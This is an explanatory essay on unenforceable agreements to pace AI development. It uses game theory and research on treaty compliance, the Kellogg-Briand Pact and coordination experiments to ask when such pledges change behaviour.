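# Unenforceable agreements on AI: how they can change behaviour and when they break down

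## What makes an agreement unenforceable, and the two games behind the dispute

An unenforceable agreement is an explicit promise between parties that no court, police force or outside power can make them keep, whether or not it is legally binding. States have made such agreements about weapons, human rights and the climate, and governments and companies now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 sets no penalties, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), and the French presidency announced the Paris Call of November 2026 without a timetable or a sanctions regime, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A promise of *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety work and institutions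 can catch up, would be more demanding because a party that keeps it may lose ground to one that does not.

Parties can break an unenforceable agreement without being punished, and those that already meant to behave well had no need to sign one. By that reasoning, signing changes nobody's conduct. Why, then, do governments spend years negotiating these agreements, and why would anyone expect signing one to make a difference?

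### Binding and enforceable

In international law, a rule is legally binding if it came out of a recognised law-making process, whether or not any court has jurisdiction to apply it or anyone imposes sanctions on those who break it. The law professor Daniel Bodansky explained this in *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments*, shortly before the Paris climate agreement of 2015. In everyday speech, a "binding" agreement is one that somebody will make you keep. Binding rules within a country usually do come with courts and sanctions, but many international legal agreements, perhaps most, provide for no judge and very little enforcement.

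A norm can also be enforced without being legally binding. Bodansky's example is the Pelly Amendment, an American law that provides for trade sanctions against states that undermine an international conservation programme, whether or not they have broken a legal rule.

Whether a text is binding depends on the intention of those who adopt it. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on this, and the chair of its drafting committee presented the current wording in June 2026 (Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*). The draft defines a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that does not "as such" create rights or obligations under international law. A clause declaring the text non-binding is normally decisive, though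 other provisions can contradict it. A title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not determine whether the text is binding. The draft excludes private entities, so a pact between a president and the heads of companies falls outside the category.

The difference between the two distinctions is clearest in arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention are all binding, yet no supreme international body has the authority to impose sanctions for breaking them, as the lawyer Treasa Dunworth explained for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*). Her survey of what an injured state can do instead is discouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to take a dispute over its meaning to the International Court of Justice, but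 only "by mutual consent", and no state had ever done so. When the Marshall Islands sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith, only the United Kingdom had both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The court dismissed that case too, because it found no dispute it could judge at the time of filing.

The UN Security Council is the closest thing to an enforcer, since it can act on any threat to international peace. But each of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. So a treaty may be enforceable against a small state but not against the United States or China. Between rivals of that size, no higher authority can enforce either a ratified treaty or a one-page accord. The injured side can only retaliate in kind or withdraw, which Dunworth counts as a lawful means of enforcement. Economists call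 such an arrangement *self-enforcing*. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, defined it as one that lasts only as long as each party believes it is better off continuing than stopping. The parties themselves judge whether a breach has happened, and their only recourse is to end the deal.

Weapons treaties nevertheless seem to hold up fairly well. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, another UNIDIR paper, found that they "largely work", that significant outright violations are rare, and that states comply because they see compliance as serving their own security. This is weaker evidence of the treaties' effect than it looks, because even perfect compliance with an undemanding treaty doesn't show that the treaty changed anything. International agreements differ greatly in how much they require, and some merely ratify what the parties were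 already doing, as Raustiala pointed out in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005).

Bodansky thinks legal form probably matters even when nobody enforces an agreement. Ratification usually needs a legislature's approval, so it shows wider support at home than a leader's signature, and other states judge the breach of a treaty more harshly than the breach of a political pledge. He thinks the best evidence is that states take more care over treaties, which would be irrational if the form made no difference. But he also notes that the Helsinki accords of 1975, which were explicitly non-legal, became one of the most successful human rights instruments, because regular review conferences kept attention on the Soviet bloc's record and gave campaigners there something to organise around. Two decades of empirical work had not settled whether legal form matters, because nobody can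 vary the legal form of an agreement and hold everything else fixed.

An enforcer may not always help. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan raise the possibility that outside coercion crowds out the parties' own reasons for keeping a deal. But they start from research on contracts between individuals, and applying it to states is a big extrapolation.

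### The prisoner's dilemma

Noncooperative game theory studies parties who cannot make enforceable agreements. The mathematician John Nash separated it from the rest of game theory in his 1950 doctoral thesis. Despite the name, parties in a noncooperative game may cooperate, but any cooperation is self-enforced, according to Econlib's biography of Nash.

Suppose two parties, A and B, have agreed to pace their AI development. Each can *restrain* (keep to the agreed limit) or *race* (develop as fast as possible). Racing after agreeing to restrain is *defection*. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

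Albert Tucker invented the prisoner's dilemma to show that an equilibrium can be bad for every player, as a speaker recalled at the 1994 Nobel Prize seminar. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A should therefore race whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both parties would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3 instead of 1.

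### The stag hunt

The other game, the stag hunt, is named after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so A should restrain. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 2 by racing, so A should race. Restraint is the best reply to restraint and racing the best reply to racing, which makes both 4, 4 and 2, 2 equilibria. In the remaining two cells each party would gain by switching. (There is also an equilibrium in which each side picks its move at random, restraining two times in three.)

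A's best choice depends on its beliefs about B in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, so racing is better for every value of *p*. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better once *p* exceeds 2/3. The puzzle about signing covered parties that mean to cheat and parties that mean to behave, but left out the party that will show restraint if it is confident enough that the other will.

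The equilibria depend only on the order of the payoffs, but the 2/3 also depends on their size, so it is an illustration, not an estimate. People who write about AI disagree about the order. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma in order to reject that case. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to the racers themselves that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game-theoretic scenarios, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This may suggest that "the AI game" is several games, depending on what the parties promise.

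A third possibility is that the parties do not want an agreement at all. In a single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get only 1 each, an ordering that game theorists call Deadlock. Only the risk of disaster that builds up over the whole race changes this. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. The totals are equal when the risk of disaster is about 13%. Below that figure, mutual caution is worse for both players, and above it the race becomes a dilemma. Two people who agree on all the rules can therefore disagree about which game is being played because they estimate the risk differently.

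### What a promise can add

The simplest kind of promise is *cheap talk*, a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and binds nobody. Saying "We will restrain if you do" can at most change *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, this has no effect because racing is the better choice at every *p*. In the stag hunt, it could raise a doubtful party's *p* above 2/3 if that party believes the promise.

A party can instead change the payoffs with a *commitment device*, an arrangement that removes or penalises its own later option to defect. The 2005 Nobel Prize background paper recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of commitment in the context of the first nuclear arms race. Suppose that each party in the prisoner's dilemma arranges to lose 3 points whenever it races. Racing alone now yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and racing against a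 racer yields 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from restraint. Restraint becomes the better move whatever the other side does. But committing is dangerous unless the rival does the same, because if only A commits, B races and gets 5 while A gets 0.

When the parties meet repeatedly, the prospect of later losses can partly replace a penalty, because A must weigh them against what it gains by defecting now. Telser (1980), in an earlier article also called *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, argued that a party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Present value depends on the *discount factor*, *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting, a gain of 2. If B then ends the agreement and both race from then on, A gets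 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. The present value of those losses is 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + …, or 2*d*/(1 − *d*). This is at least as large as the gain when *d* is 1/2 or more, so even a prisoner's dilemma can then sustain restraint without a court.

The calculation assumes that B notices a defection after one round and that more rounds will follow, with no known last one. The number of rounds a defector profits before the others notice and respond is the *detection lag*, and a longer lag requires a higher *d*. If winning the race would put the winner beyond retaliation, the prospect of later rounds gives the players little reason to keep the agreement.

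### Four views of what a signature does

On the sceptical view, an agreement without enforcement changes nothing, because the parties do what they would have done anyway. On the coordination view, an agreement selects one equilibrium where several exist by giving the parties a *focal point*, an outcome they converge on because each expects the others to expect it. On the signalling view, parties learn from each other's conduct around an agreement. Restraint reveals a rival's intentions when it is a *costly signal*, an act whose drawbacks would deter a party with other intentions. On the cost-of-defection view, a public promise makes racing less attractive even without a court to enforce it. Other states may trust the defector less, and its leader may face an *audience cost*, a penalty from voters, staff or investors for going back on a public statement.

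Someone could hold the last three of these views together. Much of the disagreement with the sceptics is about which payoff table describes AI, since a one-off prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium and an agreement cannot help the parties coordinate on a better one. Retaliation and loss of reputation both require someone to notice the breach in time to respond. Payoffs also change after signing, for example because of a technical breakthrough or a new government, so a promise that first suited both sides may not last. Some people who accept that weak agreements influence conduct still oppose them because they expect a voluntary text to be adopted instead of binding law, while its defenders expect it to lead to binding law.

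## The sceptical view: an agreement without enforcement changes nothing

The sceptical view is much older than game theory. In 1651 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If two people with no government over them agree on an exchange, he argued, whoever delivers first is at the other's mercy, because ambition and greed are stronger than a promise. Only a power that both fear can assure the first that the second will deliver too. Without such a power, Hobbes held, there is no law, and without law nothing can be unjust. He thought kings lived permanently in this condition, armed and watching each other like gladiators.

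Hobbes made an exception for cases where one side has already kept its part of the agreement. He thought it would be foolish for the other side to cheat then, because others would accept a known cheat as an ally only by mistake. But this is little help to two parties that have to act at the same time, without seeing each other's move.

The prisoner's dilemma describes that situation. With the payoffs used earlier, A gains 1 + *p* by racing instead of restraining, where *p* is the probability that B restrains. The gain is 1 if A is sure that B will race and 2 if A is sure that B will restrain. So if B's promise has any effect on A, it makes cheating more attractive.

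### Why a listener ignores the promise

Promises also don't help the parties tell honest partners from dishonest ones if both kinds would make the same promise. Suppose some parties are keepers, who restrain once they have promised to, and the rest are cheaters. B thinks the probability that A is a keeper is *q*. Both types want B to restrain, because a keeper then gets 3 instead of 0 and a cheater gets 5 instead of 1. Both will therefore promise restraint, so after hearing the promise, B should still put the probability that A is a keeper at *q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)) = *q*.

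Messages carry no information whenever the speaker wants the same action from the listener whatever the truth is, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. The notes add that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which messages carry no information. If listeners ignore what speakers say, speakers have no reason to make it informative, so listeners are right to ignore it.

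The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both of them do. In the model, the sender never reports more than the range in which the truth lies. For example, suppose A knows how dangerous its newest AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. B wants to match its caution to that number, while A wants B's caution to be 0.1 higher. A can't credibly report the exact figure, because if B believed it, A would add 0.1. It can credibly say whether the figure is above or below 0.3. B responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the figure is exactly 0.3, A would like B to choose 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so A has no reason to prefer one message to the other. Below 0.3 it prefers the low message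 and above 0.3 the high one, so it tells the truth.

If A instead wants B's caution to exceed the danger by 0.25 or more, no dividing line works and B learns nothing from what A says. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma are in an even worse position, because each wants the other to hold back in every case.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) rejected both the view that talk is always worthless and the view that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes. The sceptical argument holds only if the parties' interests conflict in a particular way. They conflict less in the stag hunt, although the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that even there a party planning to race may want its partner to show restraint.

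### Institutions as a reflection of power

Realist political scientists reach a similar conclusion without relying on a payoff table. Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) starts from five assumptions: states have no authority above them, they can hurt each other, they can never be certain of each other's intentions, they want to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. None of these alone makes a state aggressive, but he argues that together they lead states to fear each other and to seek as much power as they can relative to the rest.

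On this account the most powerful states write the rules to keep or increase their share of power. Mearsheimer accepted that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but he credited the balance between the two superpowers and saw the alliance mainly as an American tool for managing that balance. He also accepted that rivals can cooperate, as the superpowers sometimes did by signing arms control agreements, when a deal roughly reflects the existing distribution of power and satisfies each side's worries about cheating. A sceptic of this kind can therefore accept that states sign and respect treaties, and explain both by the balance of power.

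Mearsheimer's other obstacle to cooperation, besides cheating, is concern for relative gains, meaning that states care about how much the other side gets. This concern can prevent cooperation even in a stag hunt. Suppose that, in the earlier table, each side subtracts a fraction *w* of the other's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 4*w* instead of 4, while racing alone is still worth 3, because the restrained partner gets 0. Once *w* is above 1/4, racing is the better reply to restraint, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could agree that a careful pace is safer for both and still be unable to settle on it, because each cares somewhat about who is ahead.

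In their reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995), two defenders of institutions, asked why major states keep investing in institutions if they don't matter. By their account, his answer was that American policymakers disliked realism and so favoured a theory that suited them better. This is the weakest part of his case, because strong states that take trouble to shape the rules in their favour presumably expect the rules to have some effect. He has nonetheless kept to his general view, and in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) describes great-power competition as endemic to the modern system of industrialised states.

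### Shallow and deep agreements

States mostly keep their agreements, which is hard to explain on a realist view. By the 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, had concluded from this that enforcement hardly mattered. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, a lack of administrative capacity or unexpected social and economic change, and recommended consultation, technical help and transparency instead of punishment.

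Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a neighbouring district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect everybody to break.

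The important feature of an agreement is therefore its *depth*, which Downs and colleagues measured by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it, but a deep one is harder to sustain because the more the other side holds back, the more a party can gain by breaking the agreement.

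Suppose two AI developers consider a shallow limit, such as a short testing period before each release, and a deep one, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. The payoffs below are invented. As before, each side gets 1 per round if both race.

| | Shallow limit | Deep limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's payoff if both keep it | 1.5 | 3 |
| Payoff from breaking it alone | 1.6 | 9 |
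| One-off gain from breaking it | 0.1 | 6 |
| Loss in each round of retaliation | 0.5 | 2 |
| Rounds of retaliation needed if *d* = 0.9 | 1 | 4 |

The deep limit is worth far more to both sides than the shallow one, but the reward for breaking it is 6 instead of 0.1. With a discount factor *d* of 0.9, one round of mutual racing is enough to deter a breach of the shallow limit, since the defector loses 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Deterring a breach of the deep limit takes four rounds, because the defector loses about 4.9 over three rounds and about 6.2 over four. If *d* falls to 0.7, one round still protects the shallow limit, but the deep limit fails even if retaliation lasts forever, because the defector's losses add up to only about 4.7.

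Downs and colleagues did the same calculation for tariffs. In their model, two countries without an agreement each charge a tariff of 100%, and the discount factor is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two periods of retaliation. Even with the threat of endless retaliation, the deepest cut the countries can sustain is 37.19%. The exact figure depends on how they specified the payoffs, but the example illustrates their claim that deeper agreements need stronger punishment. The injured country can impose that punishment itself, and they suspected that such decentralised enforcement often works best. So an agreement between rivals can change their behaviour without an outside enforcer, but only up to the depth that their own retaliation can support.

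They then looked for deep agreements that had survived without enforcement, and found few. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. It capped aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers at 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

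Their most persuasive case is oil pollution, because there the goal stayed the same while the enforcement changed. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. One day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect. (The new rule was also much easier to check, so the penalty can't take all the credit.)

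Some arms treaties don't fit this thesis. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe brought large reductions, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by about 40%. None provided for enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded that these agreements look deep, but replied that the cuts are measured against the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed, so they may have required less sacrifice than they appear to. That is a fair point about agreements that took effect as the Soviet Union was collapsing, but it is less convincing for the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The thesis is also hard to refute, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, and so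 a sceptic can always say that a successful one must have been shallow.

### Does signing constrain states or only sort them?

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of signing an agreement concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which obliges a country to let people buy foreign currency to pay for imports and other current transactions. Members of the Fund choose whether and when to accept this obligation. It is legally binding and permanent, but the Fund offers no direct reward for accepting it and very rarely punishes a breach.

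Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used data on 133 countries, covering an average of about 20 years each. She estimated how likely a government was to restrict payments, allowing for economic growth, trade shocks, currency reserves and how long it had already gone without restrictions. For otherwise identical countries, the probability was 0.87 without an Article VIII commitment and 0.69 with one. The reduction peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, and had practically disappeared after six. Simmons concluded that governments kept their word to protect their reputation with investors and traders.

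*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) used the same data and found that governments changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. From then until they signed, their conduct was statistically indistinguishable from that of existing signatories. This is what one would expect, since the Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had liberalised. Differences between signatories and other countries may therefore reflect which countries chose to sign rather than the effect of signing, just as a drug trial could mislead if patients chose whether to take the drug.

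Simmons had controlled for the economic conditions she could measure, but Von Stein worried about unmeasured causes, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, that could lead it both to sign and to comply. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together, for the decision to sign, restrictions among signatories and restrictions among non-signatories, and allowed the unmeasured causes of signing to be correlated with those of restricting. Among signatories the correlation was strongly negative (−0.53), so the unmeasured causes that made them sign also made them less likely to impose restrictions. With this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after liberalisation and by almost nothing after that. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect in the standard model, depending on the year. Von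 Stein suggested that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because joining takes enough political effort to deter governments that don't intend to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already mean to comply and constrain them after they sign. Such a government may later face a crisis that tempts it to stop complying, and the treaty may then hold it back. Good behaviour before signing may itself be an effect of the treaty, if governments liberalise in order to be able to join. They also found that one of von Stein's variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which leaves her model without valid estimates. When they reran the model without its correction for selection, the effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between the two studies came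 from other choices, especially how each handled the time since the last restriction.

They instead matched countries that signed with similar ones that did not, based on past restrictions, economic conditions and signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories and compared the two groups over six-year periods. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and matching can't correct for anything the researchers did not measure, which was von Stein's original complaint. In a later review, Simmons herself called the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect".

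The dispute undermines the strict sceptical claim, since even von Stein found some effect in the first year. It supports the milder claim that simply comparing signatories with non-signatories exaggerates the effect of signing. Neither side's result applies easily to a race between rivals, because a government that breaks Article VIII annoys its creditors but doesn't gain a lead over an opponent that kept its word. Mearsheimer pointed out that even the defenders of institutions expected less from them in security than in economics.

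### The Kellogg-Briand Pact

The sceptics' standard example from security is the Kellogg-Briand Pact. In August 1928 fifteen states, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed a treaty in Paris renouncing war as an instrument of national policy, and most other states soon joined. It set up no court, inspectors or sanctions. Under its preamble, a state that went to war would lose the benefits of the treaty, but the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, had made clear beforehand that each state would judge for itself when self-defence required war. The United States Senate approved the pact by 85 votes to 1 in January 1929 and voted to build fifteen new cruisers a few weeks later. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

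The American law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro defended the pact in *The Internationalists* (2017). Before 1928, they argued, war was a lawful way to settle a dispute, and a conqueror became the legal owner of the land it took. The pact removed the legal basis for both. When Japan set up a puppet state in Manchuria, the United States refused to recognise it, and most other governments did the same. After 1945 the victors reversed most of the conquests made since 1928, though the Soviet Union kept some of its gains. By Hathaway and Shapiro's count, an average state's chance of losing territory to conquest in a given year was 1.33% between 1816 and 1928, and 0.17% after 1948.

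Critics accept that conquest declined but doubt that the pact caused it. The political scientist Stephen Walt, a realist, argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2017 that Hathaway and Shapiro had not separated the pact's influence from that of everything else that changed. The timing supports him, because the comparison leaves out the twenty years after the signing, and by 1948 the world also had the United Nations Charter, nuclear weapons and American military dominance over much of the globe. Another political scientist, Dan Altman, reported in *International Organization* in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but attempts to seize small pieces of territory had continued.

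Hathaway and Shapiro may well be right that the pact changed what governments regarded as lawful, and that this mattered in the long run. But by their own account it worked because other states refused to recognise conquests, which is a kind of penalty. And Japan still held Manchuria until it lost the war in 1945. An AI agreement that took two decades to change conduct would be of little use in a race that might end sooner.

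### What the sceptical view predicts

If the sceptics are right, parties will keep unenforceable agreements that require little and break those that require much. Open breaches may still be rare, because governments and companies that foresee the temptation will mostly refuse to sign demanding agreements or will weaken them first. On this view, AI developers would keep promises to publish a safety policy or test a model before release, at least while doing so required little of them. They would abandon a promise to hold back a valuable model once a competitor was close to releasing its own. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a demanding limit that rivals kept for years, although each could have gained by breaking it and had little to fear from the other's response.

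## The coordination view: an agreement selects one outcome among several

The sceptical argument holds only if racing is the better move whatever the other side does. In the stag hunt, and in some models of AI development, the better move depends on what the other side does, so signing an agreement could change how each side acts just by changing what it expects of the other.

### Focal points and the appeal of "none"

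In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon as the time. When he asked people to name the same side of a coin as an unseen partner, 36 out of 42 said heads. Heads is a focal point because people expect each other to say it, even though it is otherwise no better than tails. An explicit agreement can create a focal point where custom offers none. Two people who have agreed to meet at the library at three will both go, although nobody would punish them for staying at home.

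Schelling used the same idea to explain the limits that enemies observe in war. Two armies can both arrive at "no gas" without discussing it. "Some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom, and enemies who can barely communicate are unlikely to settle on the same answers. Neither side in Europe used gas widely on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, but it could also have supported a different limit, such as using gas only for defence. The moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 similarly ruled out all tests rather than allowing some.

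A limit of degree is also harder to keep once the parties have agreed on it. If ten is allowed, eleven is hardly different, so a party that goes to eleven can expect the others to let it pass, and the same is true of twelve. No step stands out as the point at which everyone will treat the agreement as over, whereas under a ban on gas the first gas shell does. Some numbers stand out in their own right, such as an equal share for each party. A treaty can also make a number stand out by stating it, but then only the treaty sets that number apart from the ones next to it.

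This is a problem for AI because the most obvious "none" rule may no longer be available. A ban on AI systems helping to build their successors would have been simple, but in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Most of the remaining options are limits of degree, such as how much of the research may run without people or how much computing power a training run may use.

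### Common knowledge

Suppose A and B would both restrain if they trusted each other enough, but each thinks there is an even chance that the other is bent on racing. One half is below the 2/3 needed in the stag hunt table, so both race. A go-between then privately tells each that the other is willing to restrain, but neither learns that the other has been told. As far as A can tell, B still thinks there is an even chance that A is bent on racing. A therefore expects B to race, and races too. B reasons the same way, so both race even though each knows the other is willing to restrain.

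Telling A about the go-between's talk with B doesn't fix this, because B doesn't know that A has heard, so B still expects A to race and will race itself. Each further private message removes one layer of doubt but leaves the next. Signing in the same room at a public ceremony removes every layer, because A and B each know that the other has signed, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*, which even widespread private goodwill doesn't create.

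But signing makes it common knowledge only that both parties have signed. If a party that intended to race would also have signed, A and B are back at even odds.

### How much trust restraint requires

Against a single rival, A needs to be at least 2/3 sure of restraint, and with more rivals it needs to be surer of each one. Suppose A faces five rivals. If A restrains, it gets 4 if all five also restrain and 0 if even one races. If A races, it gets 3 if all five restrain and 2 otherwise. A now needs to be at least 2/3 sure that all five will restrain. If A trusts each rival to the same degree *q* and treats their choices as independent, it needs *q*⁵ ≥ 2/3, so *q* must be at least 0.922. At 90% trust in each, the chance that all five restrain is only 59%. With ten rivals, A would need to be about 96% sure of each.

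The problem may be less severe than this, because the calculation assumes that the rivals decide independently. In practice they watch each other and react to the same events, and if all five would restrain together or race together, 67% is enough again. An agreement that makes each party's restraint conditional on everyone else's makes this more likely, but it also means that a single breach can end the whole agreement. The agreement may also not need to include every rival. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a comment in which Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, suggested that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Needing fewer parties lowers the required probability, provided that those left out can't catch up.

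Both sides also have to trust each other, and this may be harder for one than for the other. The leading Chinese companies currently publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped. For this reason, Google engineer O'Callahan (2026) argued in the blog post *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that Americans can trust the Chinese more easily than the Chinese can trust Americans. But if only one side reaches the required level of confidence, it will restrain alone and get a payoff of 0.

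### Aumann's objection

In 1990 Robert Aumann argued that players learn nothing from an agreement to play the better equilibrium of a stag hunt. In his example, two players get 9 each if both take the risky, cooperative option and 7 each if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 8 and the other gets 0. A player who intends to play safe does better if the other cooperates (8) than if the other also plays safe (7), and so will promise to cooperate.

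The stag hunt table here has the same property. Even if A means to race, it gets 3 when B restrains and 2 when B races. A will therefore promise restraint whatever it intends, so B should ignore the promise.

But a party in a stag hunt would get 4 by cooperating and only 3 by exploiting its partner, so its only reason to race is the fear that its partner will race. If it expects its partner to believe its promise of restraint, it should expect its partner to show restraint too, and then its own best move is to keep the promise. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling set out the distinction that divides the two sides. A promise of restraint in a stag hunt is *self-committing*, meaning that the sender wants to keep it if the receiver believes it. It is not *self-signalling*, because the sender would want the receiver to believe it even if it were false. In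 the prisoner's dilemma, the promise has neither property.

Both arguments are consistent, since believing promises and ignoring them can each be an equilibrium. The economist Joseph Farrell thought that the right argument depends on whether a party speaks before or after choosing its move. He found Aumann's reasoning compelling if the party has already chosen, but considered the matter open if it speaks first. Ellingsen and Östling based their answer on a model of how people actually reason, in which people think only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. The least sophisticated strategic players in this model believe promises, but without one they treat a partner's choice as a coin toss and play safe. Players who think one step further expect others to believe a promise, so they promise to cooperate and then do it. When both players think at least two steps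 ahead, talk always leads to the better outcome in this model.

### Promises in the laboratory

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared one-way with two-way messages. In its stag hunt, a safe option paid 800 points whatever the partner did, and a risky one paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Over the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs never both took the risky option when they could not communicate. They did so 53% of the time when one player could announce an intention, and 90% of the time when both could. However, the design doesn't test Aumann's objection, because a player who chooses the safe option gets 800 whatever the partner does and so has no reason to deceive anyone.

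*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) restored that reason in one of its two games. At the University of Manchester, 160 people played ten rounds each, with a different partner every time. Some played the game just described. Others played a version in which the safe option paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not. Without messages, people behaved much the same in both games. With two-way messages, pairs reached the better outcome 70% of the time in the first game and 18.5% in the second. When both players had promised to take the risk, they kept their word more than 96% of the time in the first game and less than half the time in the second. Messages also did some harm in the second game, raising the share of rounds in which one player took the risk alone from 27% to 47%.

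Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got almost the opposite result. In sessions in Barcelona, one player in each pair filled in a slip reading "I intend to play", and then both chose. All three of his stag hunts had Aumann's feature, and the trust they required ranged from 2/3 to 7/8. Pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time with messages and 16% without, and the amount of trust required made little difference. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips to check that people weren't just reluctant to break a written promise. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 games and kept that promise in 7 of the 71.

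| Experiment | Can a safe player gain from the other's trust? | Messages | Better outcome without messages | Better outcome with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One-way | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Two-way | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Two-way | 2% | 70% |
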